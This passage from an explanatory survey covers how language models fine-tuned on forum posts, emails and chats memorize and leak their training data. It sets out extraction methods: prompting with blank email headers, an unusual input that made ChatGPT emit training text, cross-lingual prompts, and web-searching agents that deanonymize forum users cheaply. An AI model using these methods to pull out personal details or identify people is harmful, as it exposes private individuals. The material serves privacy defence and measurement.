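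Chu and colleagues came close to doing this. Before scoring their models, they discarded every generated tweet that was too similar to a real one, with a limit of 0.7 on a measure called ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between, and usually combines the share of each text that the sequence covers. The number of discarded tweets would have been a rough measure of copying, but they do not report it.

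The filter can also miss copied sentences inside longer texts. If a model generates a thirty-word tweet that contains a member's entire ten-word tweet, the shared words make up all of the member's tweet and a third of the generated one. The score is 0.5, so the generated tweet passes. The researchers also applied the filter only to the tweets they evaluated, and the models could still generate the ones it removed.

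## Word-for-word copying by models fine-tuned on emails and chats

Neither the RedditPersona researchers nor Chu and colleagues reported how often their models repeated a member's own text. Borkar and colleagues counted such repetition in models they fine-tuned on emails, chatbot conversations and four other kinds of writing.

### The 50-token test

Their 50-token test is the field's standard. The model always chooses the most probable next token, and a text with the opening p and the true continuation x counts as copied only if the model's own continuation, Gen(p), is identical:

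$$\mathrm{Gen}(p) = x.$$

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes 50 tokens, about 37 words, as the field's minimum for showing that a model has memorized a text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) justified the number by looking for overlaps between a large training dataset and news articles written after it was complete, where a match could only be coincidence. Leaving out direct quotations, the paper found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and doubled that to be safe.

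Short matches are much weaker evidence of copying than long ones. A model that has never seen a very predictable text might still guess each next token correctly nine times out of ten. It would then get five tokens in a row right 59% of the time, and 50 in a row about 0.5% of the time. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of copyrighted books, reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, but it counted matches as short as five words. Cooper objects to the study on these grounds, though he accepts its longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as copying.

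The threshold of 100 tokens, or about 75 words, suits books better than a community's writing, because many forum posts and chat messages are too short to test. Marta's eight-word sign-off could never count on its own. Finding no copying is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't copy, though a positive result is good evidence that it did.

### Copying rates for six kinds of text

For each dataset, Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned three small models with one pass over one million sequences of 128 tokens. The emails came from employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The chats came from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, so ChatGPT wrote much of the text.

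| Text | Pythia 1.4B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Llama-3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web pages | 0.015% | 0.034% | 0.048% |
| Books | 0.053% | 0.061% | 0.16% |
| Mathematics | 0.31% | 0.82% | 0.69% |
| Computer code | 2.56% | 3.97% | 3.23% |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.09% | 4.60% | 6.12% |
| Enron emails | 4.59% | 2.94% | 4.11% |

In a million sequences, Pythia copied about 150 word for word from web pages, 40,900 from chats and 45,900 from emails. It copied emails about 300 times as often as web pages.

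Many of the emails share headers, legal disclaimers and forwarded text, so the model did not necessarily expose 45,900 private messages. The web sequences that Pythia copied included cookie notices, disclaimers on property listings and verses from the Bible.

Most of the chats that Qwen copied exactly were repeats. When Borkar and colleagues left repeated sequences out of the analysis, Qwen reproduced 1.9% of the remaining chats almost word for word, about three times as many as it copied exactly. This implies that it copied about 0.6% of them exactly, compared with 4.6% of all the chats.

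Even those chats shared a lot of wording with other chats. The researchers compared each copied sequence with uncopied ones that were about equally hard for the base model and that it learned about equally fast. They counted how often the eight-token runs in each sequence's ending occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. For most of the chats that Pythia copied, the typical count was between 4,500 and 5,600, compared with about 100 for the matched uncopied chats. Counts of eight-token runs did not distinguish the emails Pythia copied from those it didn't, probably because nearly all the emails share some boilerplate, but counts of 32-token runs did.

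### Larger models copy more

Borkar and colleagues also fine-tuned five sizes of Qwen, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights, on the same chats, code and web pages. The share of sequences copied, m, grew as a power of the number of weights, N:

$$m \propto N^{b}.$$

The exponent b was 0.39 for chats, 0.43 for code and 0.83 for web pages. A model with ten times as many weights would therefore copy about 2.5 times as many chats (10 to the power 0.39) and 6.8 times as many web pages. The study's accuracy figures imply that the smallest model copied about 4% of the chats and the largest about 15%.

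The formula is a rough fit to five model sizes, and for chats the true exponent could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.63. The largest model was also small by current standards, so the formula is not a reliable way to predict how much a leading commercial model would copy. It does imply, however, that a developer who checks for copying in a small model and then fine-tunes a larger one on the same posts will probably underestimate the problem. The largest model also copied 93–95% of what the smallest model copied.

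### Predicting which texts a model will copy

A developer would ideally find the risky texts before training. Borkar and colleagues built a classifier for this. It scores each text on six features:

- how far a standard compression program can shrink it
- how badly the base model predicts it, and how much this varies from token to token
- how strongly a training step on that text alone would change the weights
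- how much such a step lowers the loss on the text, in absolute terms and relative to the starting loss.

The researchers measure the step and then undo it, so the developer never has to fine-tune the model on the new data. But the classifier has to learn from one earlier fine-tuning run, with a record of which texts the model copied.

It separated copied from uncopied sequences with an AUROC of 98.5% for emails and 90% for chats, using Pythia. When the researchers ranked a million new sequences by risk, the riskiest 1% contained 95% of the web pages that Pythia went on to copy, but only 7% of the copied chats, despite the 90% AUROC. This is partly because the model copied about 4% of the chats, so the top 1% could contain at most a quarter of the copied ones. Ranking chats by how well the base model already predicted them worked just as well.

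Counting repeats worked much better for chats. When the researchers put repeated texts back into the analysis, compressibility and the number of copies together gave an AUROC of 96% for Pythia, while model-dependent measures stayed below 80%.

They then removed the riskiest sequences and fine-tuned Qwen 1.5B again. Removing the riskiest 1% eliminated copying from web pages. For chats, it lowered copying from 4.87% to 4.32%, while removing 5% lowered it to 3.55% and removing 10% lowered it to 2.90%. Removing a random 10% lowered it only to 4.54%. Removing the riskiest 10% of chats would delete 100,000 sequences and reduce the number copied from about 48,700 to 26,100.

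Removing the top 10% reduced quality only slightly, raising perplexity on new chats from 6.17 to 6.27 and changing scores on five general benchmarks by at most 1.7 points. Borkar and colleagues did not try removal on emails, and neither perplexity nor the benchmarks would show whether a model had lost a forum's catchphrases. Since the classifier tends to select text that is easy to predict and quick to learn, catchphrases could be among the first things removed.

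### Extraction by outsiders

Borkar and colleagues had the training data, so they knew which openings to try. Someone outside the company usually does not.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that an outsider can extract training text from a language model. They generated 600,000 samples from GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages, and looked for text that GPT-2 predicted unusually well compared with a smaller model or a compression program. Of the 1,800 candidates they checked, 604 contained memorized text, which they confirmed with OpenAI's help. Sixteen contained private individuals' contact details. One contained the usernames of six people in an online chat that appeared in only one training document. Some of the text could be extracted from the model even though it had since been removed from its original web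 page.

Chat training seemed to prevent word-for-word copying, because ChatGPT rarely produced training text when asked to continue a passage. Nasr and colleagues found an unusual kind of input that made the 2023 version, GPT-3.5 Turbo, stop responding like a chatbot and output web text. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct training texts for $200. They checked 15,000 outputs for personal details, and 16.9% contained real ones. They reported the flaw to OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. The method did not work on the other commercial models they tried.

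Their follow-up test matters more for anyone building a community chatbot. They gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 longest texts they had extracted from it. It completed only 3.5% of them, although it had memorized them all. A sibling model with less conversational training completed 75%. The 50-token test can therefore miss nearly all the memorized text in a model trained to chat, so developers should run it before that training as well as after.

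The 50-token test is a better guide for models without chat training. In GPT-Neo, an open model with 6 billion weights, just over a third of the texts that failed the test also appeared when the researchers generated several hundred billion tokens without using the training data. About a quarter of the texts they found this way had passed the test.

Newer models still memorize text. Cooper describes extracting an entire Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B. Other researchers have extracted news articles from ChatGPT by fine-tuning it on new data, which weakened its chat training. A community's adapter could accidentally have the same effect and bring out text from the base model's original training data that no member wrote.

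### Exact and near-match deduplication

Repeated text causes much of the copying, so the most common defence is to remove it before training. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) developed two ways to do this in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*.

The first method finds exact repeats. A program joins all the texts end to end, lists every starting point and sorts the list alphabetically by the text that follows. If one post ends "flour on the ceiling" and another ends "flour on the floor", the entries that start at "flour" sort next to each other and share three words before they differ. The program only has to compare neighbours in the sorted list, so it can search billions of words without comparing every pair of texts. When two neighbours share at least 50 tokens, it deletes the shared passage from one of the texts.

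The second finds texts that are nearly the same, such as two notices that differ only in a name and a date. It breaks each text into overlapping runs of five tokens and measures what share of the runs two texts have in common, known as the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

An email of 104 tokens has 100 runs of five consecutive tokens. If a second email differs in two widely separated tokens, each change affects five runs, so the emails share 90 of their 110 distinct runs, and their Jaccard similarity J is 0.82.

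Calculating J for every pair of documents would take too long, so the program uses a method called MinHash. A hash function turns each run into a number, and the program keeps the lowest number for each text. Two texts have the same lowest number with a probability equal to J. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 such numbers per text, in 450 groups of 20, and treated two texts as a possible match if all 20 numbers agreed in at least one group. The chance of that is

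$$1 - (1 - J^{20})^{450}.$$

The chance that two texts are flagged as a possible match is 99.5% when their Jaccard similarity (J) is 0.8, about 30% at 0.7 and 0.04% at 0.5. A slower check then confirms the match by counting how many tokens would have to change to turn one text into the other.

Lee and colleagues found one 61-word passage about wedding decorations 61,036 times in C4, a large, already deduplicated dataset of web pages. They then trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the original data and on two further deduplicated versions. Without a prompt, 1.9% of the output from the model trained on the original data consisted of passages of 50 or more tokens copied from that data. This share fell to 0.19% after near-match deduplication and 0.14% after exact deduplication, with no loss of quality on new text.

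Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* that a passage occurring ten times in the training data came out about 1,000 times as often as one occurring once. They also generated a million samples from each of two of Lee and colleagues' models, one trained on the original data and one on the data with exact repeats removed. The first produced 1,427,212 different training passages of 400 characters, and the second produced 68,090, about a twentieth as many. Doubling the number of passes over the training data roughly tripled the copying at every level of repetition, which is a reason to worry about Chu and colleagues' three passes over their tweets.

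Deduplication does not always work this well. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) lists Pythia among the models whose developers removed near-identical documents. Nasr and colleagues estimated that they could extract almost the same amount of text from the larger Pythia model whether or not it was trained with this step, about 6.8 million distinct 50-token passages. They attribute this to comparing whole documents, which leaves a repeated paragraph in place if the text around it differs. That may not be the full explanation, because Lee and colleagues' near-match method also compared whole texts and reduced copying tenfold.

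### A running joke and a much-quoted post

Text repeated in a community can belong to everyone or to one person. On the bakers' forum, 300 members have each made the doorstop museum joke. Suppose Marta also wrote a 60-token post about her divorce, and 40 members quoted it in full, each adding 100 tokens of their own.

Comparing whole documents would not catch the quotations. Any two of the replies share 56 of 256 runs of five tokens, so J is 0.22 and the chance of a match is practically zero. The model would therefore train on 41 copies of the most personal thing Marta has written, which members quoted out of sympathy. By Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel's finding, the model would be thousands of times as likely to reproduce it as a post nobody quoted.

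Exact matching at 50 tokens would find the quotations but keep the joke, which is only a few words long, so the usual threshold happens to suit communities quite well. Lowering it to five tokens to protect people's shorter phrases would delete the joke from 299 posts, and the forum's voice would be lost. Long jokes are harder to handle because members of some forums repeatedly paste whole paragraphs for fun, and a program that looks only at the text cannot distinguish these from Marta's post.

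Counting how many people posted a passage does not solve the problem either, because 41 people posted Marta's. The developer needs to know who wrote it first and whether the others were quoting. Forum software often marks quotations, and email programs mark forwarded text, so the best first step is to delete the marked text. Deduplication can then remove unmarked copies.

This also helps when a member asks for her posts to be removed. A program that keeps one copy at random may keep the one in somebody else's reply. If a developer then removed all of Marta's posts at her request, her story would stay in the data under another member's name.

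Deduplication still leaves one copy of a text, which can be enough for a model to reproduce it, as GPT-2 did with chat usernames. Lee and colleagues warn that deduplication does not protect data such as medical records and passwords, which should not be in training data at all. It also misses Marta's sign-off, which is shorter than the length threshold. Catching it would require searching for repeats within each member's own posts.

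### Filters on the output

A developer can also block copied text as the model generates it. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that rules out any token that would complete a run of ten tokens from the training data, and the model picks another instead. The filter stores the forbidden runs in a compact form, so it occasionally blocks a run that isn't on the list but never misses one that is.

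The list for an 800-gigabyte dataset took up only 1.6 gigabytes because the researchers included only runs that occurred at least ten times. That cutoff is reasonable for web text but wrong for private messages, where a run that occurs only once may be the most sensitive. Listing every run would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. A forum's archive is much smaller, so its developer could easily list every run in it.

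The filter stopped exact copying but not near-copies. Models still produced recognizable versions of the original with changed punctuation, a misspelled word or "&" in place of "and". A similar filter in Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, also let through memorized code with small differences, sometimes when the user had done nothing unusual. When Ippolito and colleagues counted close matches as well as exact ones, they found up to twice as much memorization.

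The models in that study date from 2022 or earlier, but Borkar and colleagues' threefold figure, which uses nearly the same definition of a close match, shows that the gap remains in a newer model. If a model reproduced Marta's story with two words changed, a filter for exact matches might miss it, and everyone on the forum would still know the story was hers. A looser filter would catch it but would also block more of the phrases that members share.

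## Email addresses, phone numbers and other personal details

An email address or phone number is too short for the 50-token copying test, so researchers need another way to tell whether a model has memorized one. Unlike Iruda, a generative model can make up such details and sometimes get them right. Under the counterfactual test, an address counts as a guess if the model would have produced it without training on it, even if the address is real.

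### Real addresses among invented ones

In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models trained on the Pile, a public text collection that includes the Enron emails. They listed 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers from these emails, and counted an address or number that a model generated as real only if it was on the list.

Few of the strings that looked like personal details were real, so counting them all without checking would have been badly misleading. GPT-Neo 1.3B received 5,000 prompts that ended with phrases such as "please send an email to". It produced an average of 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, of which 27 were real. Of 939 strings that looked like phone numbers, 15 were real.

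Email headers with every field left blank extracted many more addresses. When the researchers gave 5,000 of them to GPT-J-6B, the largest of the models, it produced an average of 374 different Enron addresses over three runs, or 7.5% of the address-like strings it generated. Prompting it with the opening words of real Enron emails extracted 413. A person who knows only what an email looks like could therefore extract almost as many addresses as someone who already has part of the archive.

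The models reproduced addresses much more often when they were repeated in the training data. Across all the runs, the models produced 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. An employee whose signature is at the bottom of every message is much more exposed than one whom a colleague mentioned once.

The figure of 374 is too low in one respect, because it excludes real addresses from elsewhere in the Pile. It may also be too high, because a model could have produced some of the addresses by following the pattern first.last@enron.com, as Makhlouf and colleagues acknowledge.

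### Guessing an address from a name

Suppose a company, Doughworks, gives all its staff addresses of the form first.last@doughworks. A model that has seen a dozen of them can produce the right address for Marta Lindqvist, even though she joined the company after the model's training ended. Anyone who knew her name and the pattern could do the same.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, measured how much of each detail the prompt had already given away. Their "cue" score is the longest run of characters that the prompt p shares with the detail s, divided by the length of s:

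$$c(s,p) = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(s,p)}{|s|}.$$

The cue score for an email address is the average of the scores for the parts before and after the @, weighted by length. It ignores spaces, punctuation and endings such as ".com". The prompt "The email of Marta Lindqvist is" contains all 14 letters of "martalindqvist" but no more than one letter in a row of the 10 in "doughworks", so the cue score is (14 + 1)/24, or 0.63. If Marta used Gmail, the score would be 0.95, because the word "email" in the prompt contains four of the five letters in "gmail".

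Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. They gave each model the 100 tokens that came before a detail in its training data and took its most probable continuation. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, got 527 email addresses right (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%). The average cue was 0.90 for the email addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a nearly identical number, such as a fax number that differed by a digit or two.

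The study also tested the models on 16,826 examples whose addresses were not in the training data. At each cue level, the models did about as well on these as on addresses from their training data. This is the best evidence for the study's conclusion that most reported leakage is guessing.

The conclusion doesn't cover the blank headers, which contain no name to guess from. Luo and colleagues tried prompts without names, such as "Please list some personal email addresses", on their multilingual models. The largest model produced 140 real addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, each about 0.3% by their measure, which they called negligible. Some of the addresses were general ones such as info@, but 2,074 real phone numbers would be a lot for a community chatbot to give out. When they reran GPT-J-6B on the Enron emails, every prompt contained either a name or the original text.

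A high cue does not prove that the model guessed an email address. People's email addresses usually resemble their names, so a test that excludes high-cue cases will also exclude many addresses that the model has memorized.

### Checking one document at a time

Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, tried to tie each leak to a particular document. The test used 500 documents from the Pile, 300 with an email address and 200 with a phone number. Maricato gave the model the text just before the address or number and generated 32 continuations, then did the same with text from an unrelated document. A document counted as leaked only if the exact address or number appeared after its own text and not after the unrelated text. This excludes addresses that a model produces whatever the prompt.

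Pythia 6.9B leaked 64 email addresses and 19 phone numbers from 83 of the 500 documents (16.6%). The rate was 35.8% when code or similar text came before the detail and 12.1% when ordinary prose did. Ordinary prose is closer to what a forum contains.

The unrelated text does not rule out guessing, because it lacks the person's name. If a document says "Contact Marta Lindqvist at Doughworks", a model could guess her email address after that sentence but not after a recipe, and the test would count the guess as a leak. Luo and colleagues' results on unseen addresses contradict Maricato's argument that a model cannot reproduce an unseen person's detail by chance. The 19 phone numbers are better evidence of leaks, because a phone number cannot be guessed from a name.

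Maricato also compared Pythia 2.8B with a version trained on deduplicated data. The deduplicated model leaked slightly more (14.0% against 12.8%), a difference that could easily be chance. This seems to conflict with Makhlouf and colleagues' finding on repetition, but Pythia's developers looked for duplicates by comparing whole documents, so an address that appeared in fifty different emails could remain in all of them. The deduplicated model also made about one and a half passes over its data, so it saw some documents twice, and the test was too small to detect a reduction of a few percentage points. Maricato recommends differential privacy instead, because it comes with a guarantee.

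### Prompts in another language

A developer who checks a model only in English can miss leaks. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) took English web passages that led up to 4,695 email addresses, 3,000 phone numbers and 9,005 Twitter handles. They used a language model to translate the passages into French, Italian, Spanish and German, and gave seven models the 200 tokens before each detail.

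With the English text, Qwen2.5 7B, a multilingual model, produced 328 of the email addresses. With the Spanish translation, it produced 227, or 69% as many. GPT-J-6B, which was trained mostly on English, produced 726 with the English text and 108 with the Spanish. Every model produced at most 29% as many phone numbers with the Spanish translation as with the English text.

The translations presumably kept people's names, so the models could have guessed some of these addresses too. Nazare and colleagues did not compare them with addresses the models had never seen. They did paraphrase the English passages, which cut the number of leaked addresses and handles to between a quarter and a third of the original. If the paraphrases also kept the names, guessing from names explains only a minority of the original leaks, and the exact wording was leading the models to reproduce something they had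 stored.

The study has two other weaknesses. The developers of Llama and Qwen have not confirmed that they trained on these passages, and the researchers searched the web for only 200 translations of each type, though they found no copies.

### Why the rates differ

The studies report different amounts of leakage partly because they gave the models different numbers of attempts. If a model gives the right address 5% of the time, a test that takes only its most probable answer will usually miss it, while 32 attempts have an 81% chance (1 − 0.95³²) of producing it at least once.

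Leak rates also depend on the choice of text. GPT-J-6B completed 15% of the web addresses in Nazare and colleagues' study but 0.95% of the Enron addresses in Luo and colleagues' rerun, although both studies took a single answer per address. A leak rate from one study is therefore a poor guide to how much a model would leak from another group's messages.

A developer with a forum's archive can measure memorization much better by holding back every post that mentions certain members' addresses, fine-tuning on the rest, and then using similar prompts to test for the held-back addresses and the ones left in the training data. The rate at which the model produces held-back addresses shows how much it can guess, and the difference between the two rates is a fair estimate of memorization.

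### Details that follow from many posts

Some personal details can be worked out only by combining posts. Suppose Marta writes in four separate posts that she lives in a town of 40,000 people, teaches, has twins and grew up in Norway. If one resident in 50 teaches, one in 60 has twins and one in 500 grew up in Norway, and these facts are unrelated, the expected number of residents who match all three is about 0.03, so Marta is almost certainly the only one.

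Guessing is a problem here too. A program that assumes every member of a baking forum owns an oven will nearly always be right without having read anything. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, separates the two in a formula:

$$\mathrm{Acc} = L \cdot RA + G.$$

L is the share of questions that a person's or company's public record can answer, RA is how often the program answers those correctly, and G is the share of all questions that it gets right by luck. If L is 30% and RA is 80%, the program answers 24% of all questions correctly from the record. Lucky guesses on another 20% would raise its score to 44%. In Al Ameen's test on 16 invented companies, always choosing the most common answer was right for 479 of 1,842 answers, or 26%.

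Picking the right person out of thousands is much less likely to happen by luck. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether current models can do this from people's posts. Broadly, the models summarised what someone had revealed, searched for people who matched, and gave an answer only when they were confident enough.

In one experiment, the researchers took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and usernames, then gave summaries of the posts to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 people (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, a precision of 90%. The process cost between $1 and $4 per person.

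They also ran larger matching tests without web search:

| Task | People to match | Candidates | Matched at 90% precision | Matched at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 54% | 45% |
| Posts in a general film subreddit to posts in smaller ones | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |

An older method that compares lists of attributes matched only 0.1% of the LinkedIn profiles. In the film test, the programs saw only opinions about films. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of people who had discussed one film in both places and 48% of those who had discussed ten or more.

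These people were probably easier to find than most, since someone who links to a LinkedIn profile isn't trying to hide. Everyone in the matching tests also had a true match among the candidates. If only one person in ten had a Hacker News account, and the rate of wrong answers stayed the same, precision in the LinkedIn test would drop from 99% to about 91%. The researchers also tried the agent on interviews with 33 scientists that the AI company Anthropic had partly redacted and published. They judged that it correctly identified nine and was wrong about two, but they could not fully verify the matches.

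### Datasets that replace only usernames

The agent had a harder task in the Hacker News experiment than it would with a typical pseudonymized dataset, because the researchers removed names and links as well as usernames. In a dataset like RedditPersona, one code still links all of a person's comments, so an intruder would already know which comments belong together.

Lermen and colleagues note that withholding "anonymized" tables of data has been the only generally effective way to protect them, and suggest that people should now think about text in the same way. A research team can still share its code and results, or let approved researchers use the text under supervision. Sharing a fine-tuned model is probably safer than sharing the dataset, because the model does not normally reveal which sentences came from the same person, but it can still leak details it has memorized.

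### What automatic name removal catches and misses

Developers often use software to find and delete personal details in a dataset. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) compares such tools on 100 tidy texts and 560 informal ones that had typing errors, missing punctuation, abbreviations or mixed languages. Presidio, a Microsoft tool, combines fixed patterns with a program that recognises names. Qwen2.5-3B is a small language model that the researchers asked to list the details. The table gives the share of details each one found.

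| Detail | Presidio, tidy | Presidio, informal | Qwen, tidy | Qwen, informal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 96.7% | 95.1% | 73.3% | 77.7% |
| Places | 72.5% | 45.7% | 93.8% | 47.1% |
| Email addresses | 100% | 95.2% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Phone numbers | 80.0% | 76.3% | 100% | 100% |

Both tools missed more than half the place names in informal writing. Real posts could be easier for them, because some of the test's invented towns, such as "Kellieborough", were unlike anything the tools had seen. But the scoring was lenient, counting a detail as found if the tool marked any part of it.

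A tool that removes 95% of names can still leave a person's name in the text, because members of a community mention one another often. If Marta's name occurs ten times and the tool has a separate 5% chance of missing it each time, the chance that at least one occurrence remains is about 40%.

Members also use nicknames. *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) lists these, along with typing errors and informal phrasing, among the things that traditional name recognition handles badly. OpenAI (2026) warns that its detector, Privacy Filter, can miss uncommon names, regional naming customs and initials. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) tested that detector on 32 datasets and reported an average score of 0.78 for email addresses and 0.40 for people's names. The members with the least common names in a community may therefore get the least protection.

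Detectors work much better when trained on the kind of text they will search. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports that a tool built for Dutch-language hospital notes found 99.4% of caregivers' names, as many as the human annotators, while OpenAI's general detector found 84.7%. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) gives about 95% as the practical benchmark for clinical notes. A forum could train its own detector, but someone would first have to mark the names and nicknames in a sample of its posts.

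Larger language models may also handle disguised details better. *RAT-Bench* (2026) reports that most tools remove plainly written names and addresses, but tools based on name recognition often miss these details when people spell them out or write them less directly. Tools based on language models kept most of their accuracy in these cases.

Even a tool that removed every name would leave the town, the twins and the teaching job. Al Ameen tested replacing each such fact with a true but vaguer statement, such as "a town in the north". On the invented companies, this hid from four language models every fact that the record gave in only one place, and it took 40% less editing than deletion. But on a forum, Marta's town may come up in a dozen of her posts and in other members' replies, and the developer would have to find and change every mention.

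## Detecting whether one person's writing was used

Even if a developer deleted every name, town and phone number from the bakers' forum, a former colleague of Marta's could still find out that her posts were in the training data. The colleague would need only a few of her emails, to check whether a model fine-tuned on the forum predicts them unusually well. Researchers call this user inference. It is easier to attempt than membership inference because the tester needs other writing by the same person, not the training texts themselves.

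Kandpal and colleagues were the first to try this on large language models, in a 2023 study published at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2024. They treat it mainly as an attack on privacy but point out that it could also help people. For example, if a company had trained on the forum without asking, Marta could run the test on her own emails.

### Scoring a person's other writing

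The tester needs m texts by the person and two models. One is the fine-tuned model, which gives a text x the probability p_θ(x). The other is a reference model that did not train on the person's writing, usually the base model before fine-tuning. The score is the average log of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\hat{T} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{p_\theta(x_i)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_i)}.$$

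Suppose the colleague has three of Marta's emails. Compared with the base model, the fine-tuned model makes the first email four times as probable, the second twice as probable, and the third only half as probable. The natural logs of these ratios are 1.39, 0.69 and −0.69, and the score is their mean, 0.46. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the colleague concludes that Marta's writing was in the fine-tuning data.

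Choosing the threshold is difficult because fine-tuning on a baking forum makes most writing about baking more probable, including writing by people who never joined. A score above zero is therefore weak evidence that someone's writing was used. If bakers from other forums typically score 0.5, Marta's 0.46 is no evidence that hers was. To set the threshold, the tester needs texts by similar people whose writing was certainly not in the data.

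The score measures whether the emails look more like the output of the fine-tuned model or of the reference model, and a likelihood ratio is the best possible test of that. It is a good test of whether the person's writing was used only if a person's texts resemble one another more than they resemble other people's.

### Share of the data and unusual writing

To work out whom the test can find, Kandpal and colleagues analysed an idealised case. Each model has learned its data perfectly, and the reference model trained on everyone except the person in question. Since a community is a weighted mixture of its members, they can separate one person u, with a share α_u of the data, from everyone else:

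$$\mathcal{D} = \alpha_u \mathcal{D}_u + (1-\alpha_u)\,\mathcal{D}_{-u}.$$

Dividing by 𝒟₋ᵤ, the way the others write taken together, gives the ratio that the tester measures:

$$\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)} = 1 + \alpha_u\left(\frac{\mathcal{D}_u(x)}{\mathcal{D}_{-u}(x)} - 1\right).$$

The fraction on the right measures how much more likely this person is to write x than the rest of the group. Its average over the person's own texts, minus one, is the chi-squared distance, χ². Because log(1 + t) is never more than t, the average score T̄ cannot exceed α_u times χ². Leaving the group's part out of the ratio gives a minimum, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), the average log of the same fraction:

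$$\log \alpha_u + \mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}_u \,\|\, \mathcal{D}_{-u}) < \bar{T} \le \alpha_u\, \chi^2(\mathcal{D}_u \,\|\, \mathcal{D}_{-u}).$$

A chi-squared distance of 5 means that the person's texts are, on average, six times as probable coming from them as from the rest of the group. For someone who wrote 0.1% of the data, the average score can then be at most 0.005, so the fine-tuned model makes their texts about half a percent more probable. Ordinary variation from post to post would swamp that. For someone with Oskar's 20% share, the limit is 1.0, which would make each text 2.7 times as probable. (The true limit at 20% is a little lower, about 0.69, because log(1 + t) falls well below t once t is large.)

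Marta also has a share of 0.1%, but her sign-off puts her much further than 5 from the group. Suppose the rest of the forum would produce "flour on the ceiling, peace in the house" in one post in a million. A model that has learned the forum perfectly produces it in one post in 1,000, so the sign-off alone makes her next post about 1,000 times as probable, a score of about 6.9. The minimum in the formula is also 6.9, since log 0.001 is −6.9 and the divergence is at least log 1,000,000, or 13.8. A small share therefore protects people only if they write much like everyone else.

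A real model may learn a phrase from ten posts less well than the formula predicts. The formula also uses only shares, but in practice the number of times a model sees a phrase matters too.

### Reddit users, news sites and Enron staff

Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo 125M, an open model tiny by current standards, on three datasets. For each dataset, they trained on the writing of half the people and held out the other half for comparison. They tested with a tenth of each person's texts, which they had kept out of training. The news dataset has no individual authors, so they treated each website as a person.

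| Data | People | Median texts per person | AUROC | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% | Caught at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 5,194 | 144 | 56% | 1.5% | 7.1% | 15.5% |
| News sites | 2,839 | 87 | 66% | 4.3% | 11.0% | 18.3% |
| Enron emails | 136 | 279 | 88% | 4.4% | 27.9% | 57.4% |

The formula predicts roughly this order. On average, each Enron sender in the training half supplied about 1.5% of the emails, and each Reddit user about 0.04% of the comments. Emails also contain names, greetings and signatures, while a Reddit user's comments may share only a topic or a turn of phrase.

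The Enron figures come from only 68 senders in the data and 68 outside it. With no false alarms, the test identified three of the 68 senders in the data. It identified 19 with three false alarms and 39 with six.

The Reddit figure covers only people who wrote many long comments. The researchers removed accounts with more than 2,000 comments as likely bots, dropped comments shorter than 250 tokens and kept only people who had at least 100 left. Someone who has written ten short posts may be harder to detect than the people in the study, unless those posts share something like Marta's sign-off.

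All three datasets also overlap with the web text GPT-Neo was originally trained on. The overlap probably made the test look weaker than it is, because the base model had already been trained on writing by people in both halves.

### What an average near chance can hide

A few people may be easy to find even when the AUROC is only 56%, as with the ten unusual posts among 1,000 that barely changed the average.

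When the test used its strictest thresholds, wrongly flagging one outsider in 1,000, it correctly flagged about 12 in 1,000 of the news sites in the training data and about three in 1,000 of the Reddit users. So a few sites were much easier to find than the 66% average suggests, but hardly any Reddit users were.

To measure the risk for unusual people, Kandpal and colleagues added 180 artificial users to the data. They made each one by copying a phrase of 1 to 100 tokens from one of a real user's texts and inserting it at a random place in each of that user's other texts. On Reddit, a repeated 10-token phrase raised the detection AUROC from 56% to 65%. On news sites, a 5-token phrase raised it from 63% to 69%.

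These phrases came from people's ordinary writing and appeared in random places. A sign-off is probably easier to detect because it is more distinctive and always comes at the end, where a model can learn to predict it.

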